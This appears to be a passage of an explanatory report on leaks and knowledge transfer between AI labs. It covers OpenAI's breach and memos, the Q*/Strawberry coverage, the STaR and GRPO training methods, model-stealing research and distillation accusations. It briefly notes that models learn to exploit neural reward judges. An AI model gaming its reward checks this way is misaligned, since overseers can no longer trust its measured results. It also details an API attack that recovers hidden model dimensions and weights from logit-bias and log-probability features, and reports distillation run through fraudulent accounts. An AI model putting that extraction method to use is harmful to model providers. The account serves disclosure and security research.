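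The point about national security is weaker. A private individual can sell stolen information to anyone, including a government. "No known ties" describes only what OpenAI had found, and the FBI might have found more. The theft could also be a crime without a foreign government's involvement. Section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act covers a thief who intends to profit, and breaking into a company's computers is a separate federal offense.

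Some employees feared that if one hacker could get in, so could China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI later dismissed, wrote to the board that the company's security was inadequate. Critics outside the company objected mainly to the secrecy. Center for AI Policy's *OpenAI's Undisclosed Security Breach* (2024) said the decision not to disclose the breach had left many people questioning the company's transparency and accountability. In a U.S. Senate (2024) letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, five senators cited the Times article and asked how the company would prevent the theft of "an AI model, research, or intellectual property." They also asked whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity.

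The technology site TechCrunch, cited by VCPost, considered the stolen information insignificant compared with models in development, internal systems and confidential roadmaps. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that if Anthropic's latest technology were stolen, it would probably not be hugely harmful to society, though it might help a bad actor "down the road."

Both are reasonable judgments about the danger to the public in 2024, but they have little bearing on how useful the posts were to a competitor. Engineers who discuss their work often mention what they tried and why it failed, which a rival could not learn even from a stolen copy of the finished model. Disclosing the attack would also have let other AI companies check their own messaging systems.

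### Executives' memos of 2025 and 2026

Altman's best-known warning about Google dates from October 2025 but became public only on November 20. Palazzolo quotes him as telling staff that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds" and that OpenAI was "catching up fast." OpenAI declined to comment.

Most of this is about money and morale, but the background to the memo involves Google's unreleased work. Before Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's researchers had heard that Google had developed a new AI in a way that seemed to have overtaken their own work. Palazzolo does not say how they heard. If the rumor was accurate, information about the work had reached Google's main competitor, and a leak from OpenAI then made it public. The Information added that OpenAI had recently struggled with pretraining, the area in which Google had improved.

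On December 1, Altman declared a "code red" in another memo. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), which drew on its own sources and The Information's report. Altman also wrote that a new reasoning model was ahead of Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal evaluations and could be out the following week, according to The Decoder's *Altman memo*. That test result was the memo's only research content. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, confirmed the code red on the record in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), saying that the company had declared several to focus staff on a single goal.

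OpenAI's most technical leak that autumn came from remarks rather than a memo. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the remarks, reported that in late November Chen told some colleagues about a model codenamed Garlic, which was doing well against Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in coding and reasoning. In follow-up coverage, TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* says that Garlic's pretraining included bug fixes from Shallotpeat, another model in development. eWeek's *OpenAI Fast-Tracks New 'Garlic' AI Model* says that OpenAI trained Garlic on a much smaller dataset than GPT-4.5's.

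If the part about bug fixes is right, the leak gave competitors a reason to keep investing in pretraining. When a company's pretraining stops producing gains, the approach may have reached its limits or the company may have made mistakes. The leak suggests that mistakes caused at least part of OpenAI's trouble. But it does not identify the bugs, and other companies' code may never have contained them.

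Meta had a comparable leak in early 2026. Megan Fu, a product manager, wrote in a memo that Meta had finished pretraining its next model, Avocado. According to The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year*, Fu called Avocado ten times as compute-efficient as Maverick and a hundred times as compute-efficient as Behemoth, both earlier Meta models. Fu credited better data, improvements to the technical foundation and changes to the training method.

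When Meta released Muse Spark in April, it said publicly that it could match Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). Muse Spark is probably Avocado under its release name, in which case Meta has in effect confirmed the tenfold efficiency figure. The memo's optimism was less reliable. Sources told Reuters that Avocado had fallen short of Google's models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to The Next Web (2026). The same account put the release in May or June, so if Muse Spark is Avocado, that leak was wrong about the date.

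OpenAI's 2026 memos contain less research. In March, Altman told staff that the company had finished pretraining a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" within weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*. The Information reported that he also told them OpenAI would close its video app, Sora, freeing computing capacity, and that he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams. An April memo by Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, mentions Spud but is mainly about selling to businesses and sharply criticizes Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*.

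The autumn's leaks had even less to do with research. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the company's politics. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* covers Altman's remarks to employees about proposals for developing AI safely. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a December memo from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding measure ahead of a planned stock-market listing. That memo would probably be more useful to an investor than to a rival's engineers.

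### What a rival can do with a memo

A working design lets engineers start building. From the reported description of GPT-4, a competitor could estimate the cost of a similar model and try the design at a small scale first. LoRA is an even clearer case, because volunteers could apply the published method to LLaMA within days of getting the weights.

Fu's memo says only that a tenfold saving is possible and that the gains came from data, the technical foundation and the training method. Those categories cover nearly everything in pretraining, so they barely narrow down where the saving came from. Knowing that someone has achieved a large saving is still somewhat useful, because it can persuade a company to keep funding work that has not yet produced results.

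Memos are more useful for timing and business decisions. A competitor that knows Spud is weeks away can bring forward its own launch, and a sales team that has read Dresser's plan knows which customers OpenAI wants. Most of this information goes out of date within weeks or months.

Memo writers also have motives. Sernau wanted to change Google's strategy, and Altman wanted to reassure employees while asking more of them. A rival who reads in such a memo that a model is "ahead" in internal tests cannot check the tests, and the claim may be meant to raise morale. A leaked design can also be wrong, but engineers can test it by experiment.

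The Times's sources said that the intruder took details of designs from OpenAI's forum, but did not say whether those details were complete enough to use. The posts could therefore have been more useful to a rival than any of these memos, or almost useless. A post explaining why a training run failed would come close to describing a working method, but a passing mention of a new technique might help a rival no more than a memo would.

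## Press reports on OpenAI's reasoning method before its release, 2023 to 2025

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. Journalists had been reporting on the research behind it for ten months, first under the code name Q* and later Strawberry. Outsiders can check these leaks better than most other leaks because OpenAI later announced the product and a Chinese rival published a method with similar results.

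### Q* and the board crisis

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, and he returned within days. Soon afterward, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) described a letter that several staff researchers had sent to the board before the firing. Two unnamed people said the letter warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity and was one item on a longer list of the board's grievances. One of them said some at OpenAI saw a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") as a possible breakthrough toward AI that surpasses humans at most economically valuable tasks. Given vast computing resources, the project's new model could solve certain math problems, though only at grade-school level.

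Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what Q* could do. The next day, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) reported that a source had told The Verge the board never received such a letter. Reuters' source said a message to staff from Mira Murati, a senior executive, acknowledged both the project and the letter. But an OpenAI spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to certain media stories and did not comment on their accuracy.

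Murati later said the crisis had nothing to do with AI safety, and Altman called the Q* story "an unfortunate leak," according to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*. Altman's remark comes close to confirming that the project existed, since an invented story would not be a leak, but it does not confirm that the board received a letter or that anyone had good reason to fear the discovery.

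The Information had published a more cautious account, in which Q* could solve math problems it had not seen. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* adds, based on the same reporting, that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the work and that it used computer-generated training data. The Marketing AI Institute, a weaker source, wrote that Sutskever's team expected models to reason better if they had more time to respond. Computer-generated training data and more response time were the closest the 2023 coverage came to describing a method, and specialists already knew both ideas.

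Lambert (2023) noted in *The Q\* hypothesis* that Reuters had revealed only a name and some high-level test results. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI research, guessed at the rest from published work. One guess was that the model explored several branches of reasoning and dropped the poor ones. Another was that a second model scored each step. The second guess was sensible because OpenAI had published a paper in May 2023 on rewarding a model for each correct step in a math problem, as Metz (2024) recalled in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*. But DeepSeek later got results like o1's without scoring steps, so a rival that had acted on this guess might have built something it did not need.

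### Strawberry

The next major report, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’*, had better evidence. Published in July 2024, it drew on an internal OpenAI document that Reuters reporters had seen in May, and on a person familiar with the matter. Strawberry was the new name for Q*. Two other sources had watched what OpenAI staff told them were Q* demonstrations earlier that year, in which the model answered science and math questions that no commercial model could.

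The document was mostly about goals. OpenAI wanted its models to plan ahead, browse the web on their own, carry out what it called "deep research," and handle "long-horizon tasks," which take a series of actions over an extended period. It was training them on a special dataset whose contents Reuters could not determine. A "computer-using agent" would act on what the models found. OpenAI also planned to test the models on the work of software and machine-learning engineers.

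Reuters learned much less about the method. One source said that Strawberry involved a specialized kind of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. A source also said it resembled the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which researchers at Stanford had published in 2022. The document described "what Strawberry aims to enable, but not how," and few people even within OpenAI knew how it worked. OpenAI's spokesperson discussed reasoning research in general but did not directly address Strawberry.

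OpenAI also disclosed some of this itself. Four people told Reuters that the company had been privately telling developers and other outsiders that much better reasoning was coming. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report on a staff meeting that same week. OpenAI had defined five levels of progress toward general AI, and its leaders said its systems were at the first level, "chatbots," but close to the second, "reasoners." In August, Altman posted on X about summer in the garden. Digital Trends described the post as an early hint at the name Strawberry and said it set off a new round of rumors.

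### What o1's release confirmed

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Two graphs showed accuracy rising with the amount of this training and with the time the model spent on a problem. On the 2024 AIME, a hard math exam for American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and o1-preview, the early version released to customers that day, solved about 45%.

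OpenAI's announcement does not mention Q* or Strawberry, but Metz reported that o1 was the model known internally as Strawberry. The main items compare as follows:

| Information | First reported | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q* exists and can solve unfamiliar math problems | November 2023 | Altman called the story a leak; o1 is strong at math |
| The code name Strawberry | July 2024 | Metz linked it to o1 |
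| The method belongs to post-training | July 2024 | OpenAI described reinforcement learning on the chain of thought |
| Goals include web research and a computer-using agent | July 2024 | OpenAI released products with both names in early 2025 |
| The method resembles the Self-Taught Reasoner | July 2024 | OpenAI's description is consistent with this but too brief to settle it |
| How OpenAI scored attempts, which problems it used, how much computing it spent | Not reported | OpenAI did not disclose them in its announcement |

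The leaked goals were accurate, and some described products more than six months away, which could have helped a competitor plan its own products. An engineer trying to build a reasoning model needed the information in the last row, which the press did not have.

### The Self-Taught Reasoner

The most technical item in the leak was a pointer to a published paper. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn to reason without thousands of human-written explanations to copy. Their procedure has six steps:

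1. Start with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten examples that also include written reasoning.
2. Show the model the examples and have it write reasoning and an answer for every question.
3. Discard every attempt that ends in a wrong answer.
4. For each question the model got wrong, give it the right answer as a hint and ask again for the reasoning. If the new attempt reaches the right answer, keep it but remove the hint, as if the model had managed without help.
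5. Fine-tune the original model on all the reasoning kept in steps 3 and 4.
6. Go back to step 2 with the fine-tuned model, and stop when its scores stop improving.

One example in the paper is a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. Once the hint marks "grocery cart" as correct, the model only has to explain why, which is easier than choosing among a cart, a fruit basket and a supermarket. Without hints, the model learns nothing from the questions it fails, so it stops improving once it can't solve any new ones.

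Zelikman and colleagues also showed that the procedure approximates a standard form of reinforcement learning, in which each attempt changes the model in proportion to:

- reward × ∇ log p(reasoning, answer | question)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the text it wrote, and ∇ log p is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that text more likely. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so multiplying by it discards the wrong attempts, as step 3 does.

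They tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters:

| Test | Shown a few examples with reasoning | Fine-tuned on answers alone | Self-Taught Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common-sense questions | 36.6% | 60.0% | 72.5% |
| Grade-school math problems | 3.1% | 5.8% | 10.7% |
| Adding two numbers of up to five digits | Very low | 76.3% | 89.5% |

On the common-sense questions, GPT-J scored within a percentage point of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. It did much worse on math, still failing nearly nine problems in ten. The paper alone was not enough to predict o1's exam scores.

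The method also had known weaknesses. It checks only the final answer, and the common-sense test offers five choices, so a model that guesses is right a fifth of the time, and the bad reasoning behind those correct guesses goes into the training set. The starting model must also be able to solve some problems already. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not begin improving this way even on arithmetic.

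OpenAI's description of o1 shares the central idea of Zelikman and colleagues' work, that a model can improve by practicing on its own reasoning. But o1 also learned to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one failed, and it did better the longer it reasoned. Zelikman and colleagues did not test whether longer reasoning helps. They repeated their training loop until performance stopped improving, whereas OpenAI reported steady gains from more training. OpenAI did not say whether it used hints or restarted from the original model each round.

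Other researchers had extended the method in several ways. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists variants that add reasoning at the level of individual tokens, train a second model to judge whether solutions are right, or reward a model for asking useful questions. A competitor who followed up Reuters' hint would have found several methods but no indication of which one OpenAI had chosen.

### DeepSeek's published recipe

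OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary written by the model. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the wish to monitor the model's uncensored reasoning for signs of manipulation. Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that developers had to pay for reasoning they could not see.

OpenAI had a competitive reason to hide o1's raw chains of thought. Most of the work described above is getting a model to produce good reasoning, and a rival with many of o1's chains could skip that work by fine-tuning its own model on them, which is a form of distillation. OpenAI did publish o1-preview's reasoning on a few sample problems, enough to show what it looked like but far too little to train on.

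Although OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview came out. According to *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, it was stronger than o1-preview at math, similar at coding and weaker elsewhere. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, on January 20, 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview. It released the weights under a license that, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, lets others train new models on R1's outputs.

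DeepSeek also published the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) begins with an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of human reasoning. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. A program scored the attempts by simple rules. It compared math answers with the known solutions, ran code against tests, and rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge answers to these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

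The training algorithm, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

- Advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433, ignoring the reward for format. Each right attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, whereas the Self-Taught Reasoner only discards wrong attempts. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

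In the revised version of the paper, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The model also began to write much longer answers and go back over its own work, although DeepSeek had not trained it on examples of either.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages, which Lambert described in *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned again on good answers collected from the resulting model, along with general material such as writing. A final round of reinforcement learning covered both reasoning and ordinary requests. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with the 74% OpenAI had announced for o1.

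The 2022 paper's results would have discouraged a reader from trying part of this recipe. Zelikman and colleagues found that drawing more varied attempts from the model, instead of using hints, made the results worse because more attempts reached the right answer through bad reasoning. DeepSeek relied on many varied attempts and used no hints. One likely reason for the different outcomes is the starting model. The 2022 work used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, while DeepSeek began with V3-Base, which has 671 billion in total and had already been trained on a great deal of math and code.

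The AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati says in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method works if the right answer is already among the model's top 15 or so guesses, and that training then moves it to first place. V3-Base was good enough for this because it got AIME problems right 15.6% of the time, so 16 attempts at a problem would include two or three right answers on average.

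Some of that strength may have come indirectly from OpenAI. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately use model-generated text to pretrain V3-Base, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, which DeepSeek disputes. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, could not rule out that R1 was trained on OpenAI's examples, but thought other laboratories' replications showed the recipe was probably good enough without them.

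### Did the press reports help rivals?

The dates suggest that the press reports made little difference to DeepSeek. Its researchers had published GRPO in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning, five months before Reuters mentioned the Self-Taught Reasoner, so they already had the main training algorithm and were applying it to math. The Q* story came out three months before the GRPO paper and could have encouraged them. But the 2022 paper and OpenAI's own work of May 2023 had already made math an obvious place to try reinforcement learning, because a program can check the answers.

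OpenAI's announcement was also more informative than all the leaks before it. It identified reinforcement learning as the method, which neither Reuters story had done, and showed that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. A company needs to know this before it commits a large amount of computing. DeepSeek probably had most of the parts ready by September, since ten weeks is a short time to go from that announcement to a working preview.

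The reports may have mattered more to large American competitors, which had researchers and chips but had to decide where to use them. From November 2023, they knew that some people inside OpenAI were excited about a model that could do math. A manager could have used this to argue for a bigger reasoning team ten months before o1 appeared, though no public evidence shows that anyone did. The goal was not secret. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* describes combining language models with the kind of reinforcement learning that mastered the board game Go as a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. Competitors could also have heard about OpenAI's progress from the developers it was briefing.

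The released product and public research are therefore enough to explain how rivals caught up. The leaks did not supply a method, though they may have sped up some decisions.

### The reports of slowing pretraining gains

On November 9, 2024, two months after o1's release, The Information published another leak. It reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees said that Orion was not reliably better at certain tasks, such as coding. Within days, Bloomberg gave a similar account of Google's next Gemini model and reported delays to a large model at Anthropic. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that May, told Reuters on the record that the results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Altman responded to the coverage on X that "there is no wall."

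The reports claimed that Orion had disappointed its makers and that larger pretraining runs in general were yielding smaller gains. Later evidence supported the first claim fairly well. In February 2025, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was about to release Orion as GPT-4.5, and said it would be the company's last model without a chain of thought. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4.5 solved about 37% of the AIME problems, far more than GPT-4o but only half as many as o1, which had come out earlier.

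The general claim looked weaker by 2026. Better pretraining reportedly put Google back in the lead with Gemini 3 a year later, and OpenAI and Meta also kept investing in pretraining.

These later successes do not fully refute the 2024 reports, because the reports were about size and the successes came at least partly from better methods. Researchers had known for years that each gain from size alone takes several times as much computing as the last, so some slowing was predictable. It was still a mistake to conclude that pretraining could bring little further improvement.

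The leaked result could therefore have misled a rival. A company that cut its pretraining budget in November 2024 because of Orion would have been at a disadvantage a year later.

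## Model details inferred from public interfaces and papers

Outsiders have also learned, or claimed to learn, details of closed models without an insider's help. Some studied the models' answers, and others searched papers from a company that works closely with OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed one set of figures obtained this way but never confirmed GPT-4's reported architecture.

### GPT-4's varying answers

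A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and software then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer, but GPT-4's answers varied. When someone asked OpenAI's technical staff about this at a developers' roundtable, they said they were confused too and suspected bugs or the way computers round numbers, according to *你有没深入想过,什么造成了GPT-4的输出很随机?* from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

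In August 2023, the developer Sherman Chann proposed on his personal blog that a mixture-of-experts design caused the variation in GPT-4's outputs. SemiAnalysis had reported a month earlier that GPT-4 had such a design. If Chann was right, anyone could find evidence for that report in the model's outputs, without relying on unnamed sources.

The argument depends on companies processing prompts from different users together in a batch. In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert can typically handle a limited number of tokens per batch. When too many tokens are assigned to the same expert, some are sent to another expert or skip that step. Which tokens are affected depends on the other prompts in the batch, so a prompt sent twice, in different batches, can take a different path through the model and get a different answer.

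The weakness is that the output of models without experts varies too. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the total. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A model adds up thousands of numbers at every step. If two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. In 2021, someone had already complained about the same behavior in OpenAI's Codex, a descendant of GPT-3, which has no experts.

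Later work further weakened the argument. A September 2025 paper by the company Thinking Machines attributed the variation to the way requests are batched. Willison (2025), like many others, had believed it came from rounding combined with the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish. Suiche, in *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*, illustrated the batch effect with a one-line test that multiplies many rows of numbers by a matrix, first all together and then one at a time. The results can differ slightly. The answer of a model without a mixture of experts can therefore also depend on how many other requests the server is handling, which is very close to the effect Chann attributed to experts. GPT-4's answers would probably have varied with or without a mixture of experts, so the variation is only weak evidence for one.

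### Measuring the hidden dimension

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, had a much firmer result. They measured the hidden dimension, or width, of several OpenAI models. This is how many numbers a model uses to represent its internal state just before it chooses a token. The model multiplies this list of numbers, the hidden vector h, by a fixed matrix W to get one score for each token in its vocabulary:

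- Scores = W × h

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden vector. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and between 4,096 and 8,192 hidden numbers. This leaves a pattern in the scores, which a toy model with five words and two hidden numbers can show:

| Word | Row of W | Scores for prompt 1, h = (3, 1) | Scores for prompt 2, h = (1, 4) | Scores for prompt 3, h = (5, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
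| cat | 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | 0, 1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| sat | 1, 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| ran | 2, −1 | 5 | −2 | 12 |
| the | −1, 2 | −1 | 7 | −9 |

Suppose an outsider can see the scores but not W or h. The scores for prompt 3 are exactly twice those for prompt 1 minus those for prompt 2. For "cat," 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, and for "the," 2 × (−1) − 7 = −9. The scores for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two lists, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. The lists therefore span a two-dimensional space, even though each has five entries, and the outsider can conclude that the hidden dimension is two.

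In a real model, the outsider needs thousands of lists before new ones stop adding new directions, and rounding errors make it hard to tell exactly when that happens. So Carlini and colleagues looked for a sharp drop in how much each new direction contributed. They first tested this on six open models, and their estimates were within one of the published width for five. The estimate for GPT-2 Small was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

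The same lists of scores also reveal W, though not exactly. Mixing the hidden numbers differently and adjusting W to compensate would leave the scores unchanged, so no one can tell from the scores which version the company uses.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tested five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of measuring it | Cost of recovering all of W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
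| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. It let the researchers publish the widths of three retired models but asked them to withhold the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterward.

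W is a small part of a model. In the smallest LLaMA, it has about 131 million parameters (32,000 × 4,096), or 2% of the total. The layers before it do more than multiply by a matrix, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to them. A follow-up, *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), describes how to detect a bottleneck one layer deeper, which is still very far from copying the model.

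No provider published complete lists of scores, but OpenAI and Google offered one feature that showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens and another that let developers raise or lower chosen tokens' scores. Developers could combine the two to work out the remaining scores. According to the blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which shares its title with the paper, the researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google limited customers' ability to use the two features together after a 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI did the same on March 3, 2024. In the OpenAI forum thread *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user noted the change as of March 4. The restriction makes the measurement more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so its models were not exposed.

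OpenAI's request to withhold the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo had limited effect, because a second team had independently found nearly the same method. That same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) estimated the width at 4,096. The team's raw measurement was between 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that errors had inflated it and chose 4,096 because developers traditionally use powers of two.

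The assumption that the width is a power of two is doubtful. The width OpenAI confirmed for babbage-002, 1,536, is not a power of two, and neither are two of LLaMA's four widths. A width of 4,608, or 36 × 128, would fit the raw measurement without any errors.

Finlayson and colleagues also inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a width of 4,096 are about that size. A standard Transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, so one with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers would have about 6.4 billion. But the number of layers cannot be inferred from the scores, and Finlayson and colleagues acknowledged that the total parameter count could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

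### Sizes printed in Microsoft's papers

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, October 2023) compared a small code-writing model from Microsoft with nine other systems and included a table that gave GPT-3.5 Turbo's size as 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's. This looked like an accidental disclosure because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and runs its models for customers, so some Microsoft employees presumably know how large they are. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5 might be a strong example of the efficiency potential* described the number as a "leak" and presumed that OpenAI had distilled and compressed GPT-3.

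The paper's researchers soon withdrew it. In their notice, they called the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture" from a web article they had failed to cite, and said they had no direct knowledge of the model's size. The article, a February 2023 Forbes piece, appeared before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. By November 8, the blogger xdots (2023) had found a version of the paper on Microsoft's website that listed the size as "Unknown."

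The withdrawal does not show that the figure was wrong, because Microsoft would probably also have withdrawn the paper if the figure were a genuine leak. But the Forbes article contained the same figure, which is enough to explain how it got into the table.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with the measured width. At a width of 4,096, an ordinary Transformer would need about 100 layers to reach 20 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3's 96. At 4,608, it would need nearly 80. A mixture of experts with 20 billion total parameters and 7 billion active would fit both estimates, but either estimate could be wrong.

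A later paper from Microsoft and the University of Washington listed sizes for several closed models. Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested how well models find and correct mistakes in clinical notes, and added approximate parameter counts for context:

| Model | Parameters, as estimated in *MEDEC* |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion |
| o1-preview | 300 billion |
| GPT-4o | 200 billion |
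| ChatGPT | 175 billion |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 175 billion |
| o1-mini | 100 billion |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 billion |

Ben Abacha and colleagues wrote that they took the estimates only from public articles and could not vouch for them. They cited a page on Thompson's website, which had also circulated the GPT-4 leak. Their figure for GPT-4 is exactly eight times 220 billion, so it very likely originated in Hotz's podcast remark. Their figure for ChatGPT is almost nine times the one in *CodeFusion*, which would be strange if both teams had inside information. Ben Abacha's team also had no obvious way to know the size of Claude, a model from a competitor of OpenAI.

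Neither paper adds evidence about any model's size. Although both carry Microsoft's name, the sizes they give come from web articles that the researchers had read.

### What distillation takes

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, transfers behavior such as how to break a programming task into steps or when to use a tool. It does not reveal the other model's architecture, its training text or how its makers scored attempts in reinforcement learning. A developer who uses distillation still needs a capable pretrained model to start from.

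Behavior copied from a model also goes out of date when a newer model is released. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A company that knew how Anthropic trained its models would have less need to copy each new one.

A model's behavior and the methods used to train it are not always clearly separate. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, in place of a scoring system that developers normally have to build themselves. DeepSeek's prompts also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Claude's responses to those prompts would still not reveal how Anthropic taught it to reason.

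### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation of distillation in January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek disputes the accusation.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell access to in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses and other technical data, and had traced DeepSeek's to specific researchers. Outsiders cannot check this because only Anthropic and its partners have the records.

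DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 512 attempts at problems in each training step, so it would have produced 150,000 attempts in about 300 steps. An answer from Claude may be worth more than an attempt by a weaker model, but 150,000 answers is still a small amount of data for a large developer.

In a June letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had found so far. When Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment. They quoted Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying the whole industry uses distillation and Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder." The first point is true, but it does not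 answer Anthropic's charge about fraudulent accounts.

In July, US officials alleged that Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model through intellectual-property theft. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence of distillation and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

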